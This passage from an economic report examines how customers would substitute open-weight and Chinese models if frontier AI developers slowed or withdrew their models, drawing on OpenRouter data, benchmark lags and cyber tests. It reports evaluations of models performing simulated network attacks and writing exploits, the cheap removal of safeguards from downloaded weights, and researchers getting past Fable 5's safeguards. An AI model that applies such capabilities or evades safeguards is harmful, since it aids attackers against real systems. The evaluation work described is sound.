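Customers' response to price is hard to estimate because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by studying open-weight models that several hosts sell. Each model is identical at every host, so if a host's share of that model's traffic changes when it changes its price, the shift should reflect price and not quality. After allowing for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, they found an elasticity of −1.11, meaning that a host that raises its price by 1% loses about 1.1% of its tokens. A simpler version, which allowed for differences between models but not between hosts, gave −1.08.

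This elasticity measures how readily customers change hosts, which is about the easiest switch to make. OpenRouter's software also makes some of these choices automatically, partly based on price. Demirer and colleagues expect the whole market's elasticity to be substantially smaller in the short run, though it could be larger over several years as firms find new uses for AI.

A smaller market elasticity weakens a slowdown because fewer customers give up on AI when the members' prices rise, so a larger share of the use that members lose goes to outsiders. The dominant-firm table above used a market elasticity of 1.1. With a fringe elasticity of 2, lowering the market elasticity to 0.5 raises the leakage rate for a pact covering half the market from 48% to 67%.

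Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, examined whether customers switch between open-weight and closed models as easily as they switch within each group, which is closer to the question in this report. This student study from New York University covers the 27 weeks to February 2026. Individual models' prices hardly changed, so Lisk combined each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices did change. He then fitted a nested logit, a version of the logit model that allows closer substitution within groups than across them.

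When one product's price rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group (closed or open-weight) rises by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%. Substitution within the groups is about 15 times as strong as substitution between them, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 49. The companies most likely to join a slowdown mainly sell closed models, and many likely outsiders publish their weights, so the two groups roughly match members and outsiders.

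The study's own-price elasticity, −0.78, is much less secure because it depends on how much potential demand lies outside OpenRouter, which Lisk had to assume. Halving the assumed outside demand changes the elasticity to −1.10, and doubling it makes the model break down. The 15-to-1 ratio is more stable near the main assumption. Part of that ratio could still reflect price, since most open-weight models are cheap and cheap models may compete mainly with each other.

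Customers' loyalty to closed models would protect a slowdown only while some closed models remained available. If all closed developers withdrew their models together, customers would have to use open-weight models or go without.

#### What people prefer when they cannot see the brand

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) separates the quality of answers from habit and brand. It uses votes from LMArena, a website where a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site chooses the models at random, so a model's results do not depend on the kind of customer it normally attracts. From about 129,000 English-language comparisons in mid-2024 and mid-2025, Caoui estimated how much people value a model's ability, tone and formatting for different kinds of request.

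He then used the estimates to compare the models available in July 2024 with those available a year later. The benefit to the average user rose by 38% if people pick the best model for every prompt, and by 54% if they stay with one developer. In the first case, greater ability accounted for 61% of the gain. The share was 71% for coding and 56% for practical advice, with style and formatting making up the rest.

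Reversing these figures gives a rough estimate of what customers would lose if they had to go back to models from a year earlier. People who choose model by model would lose about 28% of the benefit, and those who stay with one developer would lose 35%. A less capable substitute may therefore satisfy many people who want advice or a letter, if it writes the way they like, but programmers would notice the difference more.

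Caoui's calculation compares the models available at two dates a year apart and does not simulate a withdrawal. It leaves out prices and switching costs, and it assumes everyone keeps using AI, so it can't produce a diversion ratio. LMArena's visitors are also more technical than the public, although Caoui adjusted the mix of requests to match ChatGPT's.

### The rise of Chinese models in 2026

Closed models' share of usage on OpenRouter fell sharply in 2026. Journalists have published several figures for Chinese models' share of tokens, some of which appear to contradict each other.

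The 46% figure comes from CNBC. In the passage Human Progress quotes, CNBC counts only tokens used by US companies on OpenRouter. Chinese models had 4.5% of these tokens in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% every week from 8 February 2026, peaking at 46%. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* repeats the numbers as shares of traffic on the platform, which makes them sound like figures for all customers.

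The 63% figure also covers US companies. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) credits it to GuruFocus, a financial data company, and a similar figure of roughly 60% to Bloomberg. Fortune (2026) reports a record 58% for American firms by mid-July, and more than 60% for all OpenRouter customers in August. Aigazine reports 61% from earlier in the year, but only for the ten most-used models.

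| Chinese share of tokens | Publisher | Whose use | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | CNBC | US companies | Highest week from February to about the start of July |
| 63% | GuruFocus | US companies | First week of July |
| About 60% | Bloomberg | US companies | July |
| 58% | Fortune | US companies | Mid-July |
| More than 60% | Fortune | All customers | August |
| 61% | Aigazine | All customers, top ten models only | Early in the year |

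Rapid growth may explain part of the gap between 46% and 63%, but probably not all of it. Quartz (2026) still reported CNBC's 46% peak on 7 July, and a record of 58% in mid-July cannot be right if the share had reached 63% two weeks earlier. The publishers may have averaged over different periods, treated free requests differently or used different rules to decide which customers are American. The safest conclusion is that Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter rose from under 10% to around 60% in about a year.

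That large change undermines any claim that American customers won't use Chinese models. Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that the switch saves millions. But a share of tokens differs from a share of spending or of important work. An OpenRouter analyst quoted by Quartz put the Chinese models' prices 60% to 90% below those of leading American ones. If Chinese models handle 60% of tokens, they account for about 13% of spending at a 90% discount and 38% at a 60% discount. Some of that money goes to independent hosts instead of the developer.

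In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese models grew to more than half of its usage. He writes for Sacra, which sells research on private companies to investors.

Token use also depends on the type of work. Agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than a person asking questions. OpenRouter's chief operating officer said that Chinese models are "disproportionately represented" in US companies' agent workflows, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, a newsletter from SUFE, a university in Shanghai. One busy agent on a Chinese model can use more tokens than hundreds of employees asking an American model short questions.

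American models' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from roughly 70% in late August 2025, by Fortune's account, to about 30% a year later. But total traffic grew from a little over 3 trillion tokens a week, according to Lisk's data, to more than 20 trillion, so weekly use of American models rose from a bit over 2 trillion tokens to about 6 trillion. Chinese models took most of the growth. Some of it might otherwise have gone to American developers, but these totals are not enough to calculate a diversion ratio.

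### What happened when OpenAI cut its prices

A discount in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July: Luna, the cheapest, Terra in the middle and Sol at the top. Luna and Terra were half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. The widely repeated results come from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. OpenRouter takes a percentage of what its customers spend, so it has an interest in showing developers that discounts work.

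Daily use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level and use of Luna to 13.8 times, while use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose by about 11%. Together, Luna and Terra went from 0.7% of all OpenRouter tokens to 7.8%. OpenRouter attributes about three-quarters of that 7.1-percentage-point gain to share lost by other developers and the rest to share lost by other OpenAI models.

As with Grok, that split describes shares, not token volumes. Most other developers' volumes rose during the discount, though Anthropic's did not. The result could mean that some customers left rivals, or that many gave the discounted models new work. OpenRouter groups all the competitors together, so its figures don't show how much of the lost share belonged to Chinese developers.

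The discount was also deeper than 50%. On 30 July OpenAI cut its list prices by about 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported. With the promotion on top, customers paid 90% less for Luna and 60% less for Terra. On a logarithmic scale, those cuts and the rises in use imply elasticities of roughly −1.1 and −1.9. Both may be too large, because the comparison period includes the models' first days on sale, when use was probably growing anyway. Price clearly had a strong effect, however, because Sol launched on the same day and its use barely grew until it received its own half-price offer on 17 August, when use jumped immediately.

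About 32% of the customers who tried Luna or Terra during the promotion used them again in the six days after it ended. Total use was 38% higher than during the promotion, so the customers who stayed must have included some very large ones. But the list-price cuts were still in effect, and Luna cost these customers 80% less than at launch. Their behaviour shows little about whether they would have stayed at the original price.

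The episode also shows that members can narrow the price gap. In September, OpenAI's finance chief said Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, according to Fortune (2026). Companies in a slowdown could try to keep customers the same way, if they had enough chips to serve them and could afford the lower prices.

### What slows a switch

OpenRouter removes most of the technical work of changing models. Much of the remaining work is testing, because prompts, tools and the surrounding software can become tuned to a particular supplier, as Lisk notes. A careful firm will run past cases through the new model, compare the results and rewrite the prompts where the new model does worse.

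Agents make this harder because small errors add up. If an agent has to complete 50 steps correctly, and each step independently succeeds 99.5% of the time, it finishes about 78% of its tasks. A short test could easily miss a drop to 99% per step with a new model, but the agent would then finish only about 61% of its tasks.

A company with a contract to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider may lose money by moving its AI work elsewhere, but it can switch fairly easily between members whose models that provider sells.

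Security approval usually involves more people. Before staff can send customer records to a new supplier, a large company may want to know who can read the data, how long the supplier keeps it and what happens after a breach. Its lawyers may need new terms, and some clients may also have to agree.

A company barred from sending personal data to China cannot use a Chinese developer's own service for that data, but it may be able to use the developer's open-weight model through a host in Europe or the United States. By late 2025, Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open-weight models with at least ten hosts each, and hosts differ in nationality and in their rules on data. Some organisations object to Chinese models wherever they run, so a local host does not help them.

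None of these studies measured how long the whole process takes inside a large company. The delay would matter most in a short slowdown. If approval takes three months, a two-month release delay would end before a company could switch, but a year-long pause would leave it plenty of time. A company might also approve a replacement faster if it had lost its main model than if it only hoped to save money.

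The same obstacles could make it hard for members to win customers back. *State of AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, observes that users who switch after a major advance in capability tend not to return. A venture capitalist told Fortune (2026) that companies have been adapting open-weight models to specialised data. A firm that has paid for that work has less reason to switch back when a slowdown ends.

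### Unusually mobile customers, and a different kind of choice

People who use OpenRouter chose a service designed mainly to make switching easy. Many are software developers or start-ups, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent use in Demirer and colleagues' data. The records leave out people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps and companies that buy directly from a developer. OpenRouter was also a small part of the market in 2025, handling a little over 100 trillion tokens that year, about as many as Azure's AI service handled in the second quarter alone. Its customers probably show how fast switching can happen when little stands in the way, and the average business would take longer.

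The other problem, which is harder to correct, is that nearly all the switching in these records was voluntary. Customers switched when another model became better or cheaper, started with the tasks that suited it, and could switch back if the results disappointed them. They would keep much of that freedom if a release were delayed, so the launch data are a reasonable guide to what customers do when an outsider overtakes a member.

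A withdrawal would force every customer to move at once, including those who had already considered the alternatives and rejected them. Some would accept a weaker model, some would go back to doing the work by hand, and many would try another member's model first. Switching could be faster than in the OpenRouter data because customers could not stay, but outsiders might keep a smaller share of the work if their models could not do it well enough.

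## How well open-weight models and self-hosting can replace restricted models

In early December 2026, the most capable model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Other leading open-weight models included GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), DeepSeek's V4 series, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. How well these models could replace a restricted one depends on the kind of work and the cost of running them.

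### How testers measure the gap in months

Testers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open-weight model's score on a common index to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. By the same method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

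The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although its score hadn't changed. The model was 29 days older, and the closed frontier had advanced to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, repeats the comparison for every day in a period and averages the results. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was four months behind on average, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant, which favours open models when scores are uncertain. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag becomes six months.

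Both methods probably understate the gap. Laboratories often have stronger unreleased models, and Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers tune them to the public tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which uses some tests of its own, finds longer lags. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

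The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it uses private questions or unpublished answers. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points in the old version and by 12 in the new one, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The company also replaced several tests with harder ones, so the wider gap can't be attributed entirely to tuning on public questions.

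Moonshot had not yet released the weights of K3.1 Pro. The best models that customers could download scored 32, compared with 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller closed model. The release of the K3.1 Pro weights a week later closed more than half of the 26-point gap. An average lag hides these jumps. A firm that lost its model in late October would have had a much worse replacement than one that lost it in mid-November.

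### Chat, coding and long tasks

Open-weight models come closest in ordinary conversation. On Arena, the blind-voting site formerly called LMArena, the leading model scored 1527 in the week of 16 to 22 November and Kimi K3 scored 1488, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). On the usual Elo scale, 39 points means that voters would prefer the leader only about 56% of the time. (K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower, at 1482, so a better model for difficult work isn't necessarily one that people like talking to more.)

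Evidence on whether open-weight models can replace restricted ones for programming is mixed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when Kimi K3 appeared in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of building web pages. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas almost nobody had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work.

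Open-weight models fall further behind on unfamiliar problems, though. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, they scored 75% and 81%. The gap was much wider on CAISI's own private test, in which a model has to rewrite a working program in another language. GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the hidden checks and GPT-5.5 passed 78%. A customer who had read only the public results would have expected GLM-5.2 to be a far better substitute.

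The gap is similar on long scientific tasks. In Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of a set of research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34%, and the best model with weights already released completed 13%. But K3.1 Pro came first among all the models tested, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. So open-weight models can do well on long tasks, but their performance is less even, and a firm can't tell from an overall score whether they are strong or weak at the work it needs done.

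For a slowdown, the gap on research tasks matters most, because automated research is the main concern of the 2026 proposals.

### Cybersecurity

Hacking ability needs separate treatment because a weaker model can still do serious harm. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 machines (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

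The institutes also asked models to write programs that exploit 41 known security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a longer lag on long tasks than on short ones. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than exercises and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. In AISI's tests of models from 2025,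 the lag was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber tests.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Type of work | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
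| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General index | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General index | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber exercises | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated cyberattack | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

A model that is six months behind can still be dangerous. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, an October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, describes how GLM 5.3 built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped.

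The gap can also be misleading because the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, while ordinary customers get versions that block much of this work. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of it. A criminal therefore chooses between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that rarely does, so the relative hazard of an open-weight model could exceed 1 even for cyberattacks, where its abilities are weaker.

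### What it takes to run a large model

A company that self-hosts a model needs enough chip memory to hold all of it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). If each parameter takes one byte, the model needs 2.8 terabytes. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten would just hold the compressed model. But the chips also need working memory for every conversation in progress, and they usually come in servers of eight. A realistic minimum is therefore two servers, or 16 chips, which leaves about 0.85 terabytes for conversations.

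A firm with simpler needs can use a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier. A slowdown would do little to stop someone from summarising documents on a desktop computer.

Whether self-hosting Kimi K3 saves money depends mostly on how busy the machines are. Fortune (2026) gives Moonshot's price as $15 per million output tokens. The other figures are assumptions: the 16 chips rent for $3 an hour each and can together produce 5,000 tokens a second, and two engineers maintaining the system cost $250,000 a year each.

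The rent is then about $420,000 a year and the total cost about $920,000. The system would produce about 158 billion tokens a year at full capacity. Its utilisation is the share of that capacity the firm uses.

| Utilisation | Cost per million tokens, rent only | Cost per million tokens, with staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $27 | $58 |
| 25% | $11 | $23 |
| 50% | $5 | $12 |
| 80% | $3 | $7 |

At $15 per million tokens, the firm breaks even at 18% utilisation if it counts only the rent and at 39% if it includes the engineers. An office that keeps the machines fully busy for 50 hours a week and idle the rest of the time would reach only 30%. Including the engineers, its tokens would cost nearly $20 per million, more than Moonshot charges. If the software processed 10,000 tokens a second instead of 5,000, the cost per token would halve. The example leaves out charges for input text, which can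 make up much of the bill for an agent that keeps rereading long files.

Anthropic's Fable cost $50 per million output tokens, so a firm that had been using it would save money by self-hosting Kimi K3 above about 12% utilisation. But the firm could save most of that $50 without renting chips, by paying Moonshot or another host to run the model. Z.ai charged $4.40 for GLM-5.2, less than self-hosted Kimi would cost even at full capacity. At these prices, few firms would self-host a model this large just to save money. Those that did would more likely want to keep their data in-house or have a model that no supplier could take away.

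Prices per token can also be misleading because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. On cyber exercises that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. However, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

#### Buying or renting the chips

Suppose the firm instead buys its two servers for $600,000, uses them for four years and pays $60,000 a year for power and space (again, all assumptions). Its hardware then costs $210,000 a year, half the rent, and the break-even utilisation, including staff costs, falls from 39% to 30%. But the firm has to pay in advance, may wait months for delivery, and still owns the servers if the slowdown ends after half a year.

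Renting suits a restriction of unknown length better, since a firm can stop paying when its old model returns. But a joint withdrawal would send many firms to the same rental companies at once. If the price doubled to $6 an hour, break-even in this example would rise to 57%. Members' idle chips might ease the shortage if the rules allowed members to rent them out.

Staff may be the harder thing to find quickly. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Tanium, described the early decisions about which model to use, how to host it and which tasks to start with. A firm must also check the files it downloads for malicious software.

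### The same weights from different hosts

A third-party host spares customers this work. Hosts of the same open-weight model offer different products even though they start from the same file, because they compress it differently, use different software and handle busy periods differently.

In *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (September 2026), He, Wen and colleagues sent identical questions about mathematics, classification and extracting information to competing hosts of six open-weight models. For each model and task, they recorded each host's accuracy, response time and cost. Prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8, and response times by a factor of up to 68.

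Accuracy hardly varied between hosts on easy tasks. All the hosts of Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model, classified every test item correctly. On multi-step mathematics, the same model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 hosts. Some of that spread may be chance, because these first tests were small, but hosts also differed in larger tests with 100 to 150 questions per host. One host's copy of Llama did almost as well as the others on general knowledge but failed badly at multi-step reasoning, so a trial with simple questions would have missed the fault.

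More expensive hosts were generally faster, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more often available. In 5 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host was more than 5 percentage points below the best one, which He and colleagues considered unacceptable. The cheapest acceptable host typically cost about half as much as the most expensive one. When He and colleagues repeated the tests over the next 43 days, the best choice sometimes changed because a host had left the market, limited its traffic or become less accurate.

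The six models were older and mostly much smaller than Kimi K3, so hosts of the latest models may vary more or less than these did. But a customer who suddenly loses a closed model has little time to test hosts. It might get worse performance than in the published benchmarks and blame the model instead of the host. If enough customers gave up on open-weight models for this reason, leakage would be lower at first and rise as they found better hosts.

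### Which companies have moved

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their main examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

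Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

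Interviews with technology executives, by contrast, suggest that adoption is still limited. The chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC told Kulp in August that clients were asking about open-weight models but that he didn't see them in use "at scale". An economist at Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, called the growth in spending on them "marginal but meaningful". An executive at the software company SmartBear was still working out which tasks would be worth moving to open-weight models. Smartsheet's chief executive said the company mostly used Anthropic and Amazon models and might later send simple tasks to open-weight ones.

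Ramp's records support the more cautious view. Fortune reported in August that 6.1% of AI-buying businesses on Ramp paid for a platform serving open-weight models in July, up from 4.5% in January. But by then Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled more than half of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter.

These accounts differ largely because they measure different things. Ramp counts the firms that pay a particular type of supplier. A firm that downloads Qwen and runs it on servers it already rents from a cloud company would show up in Ramp's data as a cloud customer. IANS notes that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

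Even heavy use of a cheap model may cost very little. If each of Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges used 2,000 tokens, the total would be 160 million tokens a day. At $0.87 per million, DeepSeek's output price for V4 Pro, that would cost about $139 a day, or $51,000 a year. At Fable's price, it would cost $2.9 million a year. A company could move many tokens to open-weight models, and its accounts would show almost no sign of it except a smaller bill from its old supplier.

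The committees also chose companies already known to use Chinese models, and they had a political case to make. They describe their examples as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb told CNBC that it runs mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese ones is "limited" (Cheng, *China's cheap AI flood*, 2026). That could well be true even though its assistant answers 80,000 messages a day, if its programmers and analysts use far more tokens with other suppliers.

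Companies that have moved work to open-weight models tend to move one task at a time. DoorDash's technology chief told Fortune that the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending by encouraging more employees to use Kimi and GLM. Cursor's maker used Kimi as the starting point for its own coding model. Lindy, which dropped Anthropic altogether, looks like an exception among the companies named in these reports.

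The evidence suggests that many firms have tried an open-weight model or run one for a narrow purpose, but few rely on one for their hardest work. During a slowdown, firms that have done this could switch sooner because someone on staff would already know how to set up and test a replacement. Banks and hospitals may be further along than most because strict data rules already give them a reason to run models locally.

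Switching between open-weight models can be slow. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system would take six months. Replacing an equally embedded closed model with an open one could take about as long.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall the model. AISI notes that the developer also can't monitor for misuse, ban users or improve the safeguards on existing copies. The House chairmen add that people can modify a model, rename it and build it into other products, so its users may not know where it came from. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards, which the chairmen estimate costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

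Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai could use the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but after the release it could do nothing about copies whose safeguards users had removed.

Members of an agreement could still make the published models harder to use. Governments could order hosts to stop serving them, and cloud companies could refuse to rent chips for them. Those measures would mostly affect law-abiding businesses, which may account for most use but little deliberate misuse.

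Customers can keep a downloaded model permanently, but its knowledge of events and software goes out of date, and it falls behind as other models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell behind by 29 days within a month of its release. If frontier models stop improving, this disadvantage mostly disappears. The gap between existing open-weight and closed models would stay the same, and customers could take their time adapting an open-weight model to their work.

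"Frozen" is also a little too strong, because owners of the weights can continue training them. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its improvement came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text. Cursor's use of Kimi shows that a company can do the same with another company's weights. A rule that stopped only new pretraining would still let members improve models this way, and outsiders could do so even if the rule covered post-training.

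Developers may stop publishing the weights of their newer models. The House chairmen write that some recent licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Meta, which turned away from its open Llama models, signalled a return to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, according to Kulp. If the leading open developers outside a slowdown closed their best models, customers would have to buy from them directly. Those developers would then earn more, but they could also cut customers off.

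### Whether a frontier slowdown would slow open models too

Some of the pressure on a slowdown would ease by itself if open-weight models improve mainly by copying closed ones. A developer can copy a stronger model through distillation, which means sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. The developer needs only ordinary access to the stronger model, or a way around the limits on that access.

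The House chairmen write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on these answers. The investigations are good evidence that copying happens, but weaker evidence of how much it contributes to that progress. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

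Kimi K3 beat leading American models at building web pages but could not complete a single top-severity exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this unevenness. American developers block most requests for exploits, so a company that trained on their models' answers would collect plenty of good web pages and very few working attacks. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into security. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled" and thinks Moonshot is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining, as one would expect if copied answers helped mostly with post-training.

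Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence of independent progress than it looks, because a developer would use copied answers during post-training. The model's hacking ability is better evidence. According to the House chairmen, an American AI developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so Z.ai couldn't have copied its answers through an ordinary account. Z.ai may have learned from weaker models that were on sale, but it would still have had to do much of the work itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also hard to explain by imitation alone, although a company can combine answers from several models with practice of its own.

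This evidence is not enough to determine what share of open models' progress comes from distillation. It does show that open developers copy, and that they can also advance in areas where they have little to copy.

How much this helps a slowdown depends on what the slowdown restricts. Under a training pause, outsiders can keep copying the members' existing models, but, as in Gan's model, they have less left to copy as they catch up. Suppose an outsider starts four months behind and, for simplicity, catches up at its usual pace. If all its progress came from copying, it would draw level after four months and stop. If half its progress were its own, then a year into the pause it would be ahead by four months of progress at the frontier's pre-pause pace. If all its progress were its own, it would be ahead by eight months.

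If a member finishes a better model but keeps it in-house, customers can't buy it and outsiders can't copy it by collecting its answers. The substitutes that customers might switch to then improve more slowly for as long as the delay lasts. Withdrawing models already on sale would also end the copying, but outsiders would keep the answers they had collected.

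## What happened when models were withdrawn or blocked

A few times since 2023, a government or developer has abruptly cut off people who wanted to keep using a model. These cases resemble a deployment pause more closely than voluntary switching does. They are natural experiments because the customers didn't cause the change, so a difference in their behaviour before and after it probably reflects the loss of the model. However, none was a joint pause, since each involved a single developer, country or buyer.

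### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Opus 4.8 and the other older Claude models stayed available.

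The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the substitutes had a relative hazard of about 1 for this behaviour, and the order removed very little of the risk that prompted it.

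On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these go to Opus 4.8 instead. Until 7 July, subscribers on most plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that, they had to buy credits to use it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster reports of serious safeguard failures, and computing power for testing.

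#### Where the requests went

The most detailed usage figures come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website based on OpenRouter's daily records. Anthropic's share of prompt tokens (the text that customers send to models) fell from 20.7% in the launch week to 17.6% two weeks later. The share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

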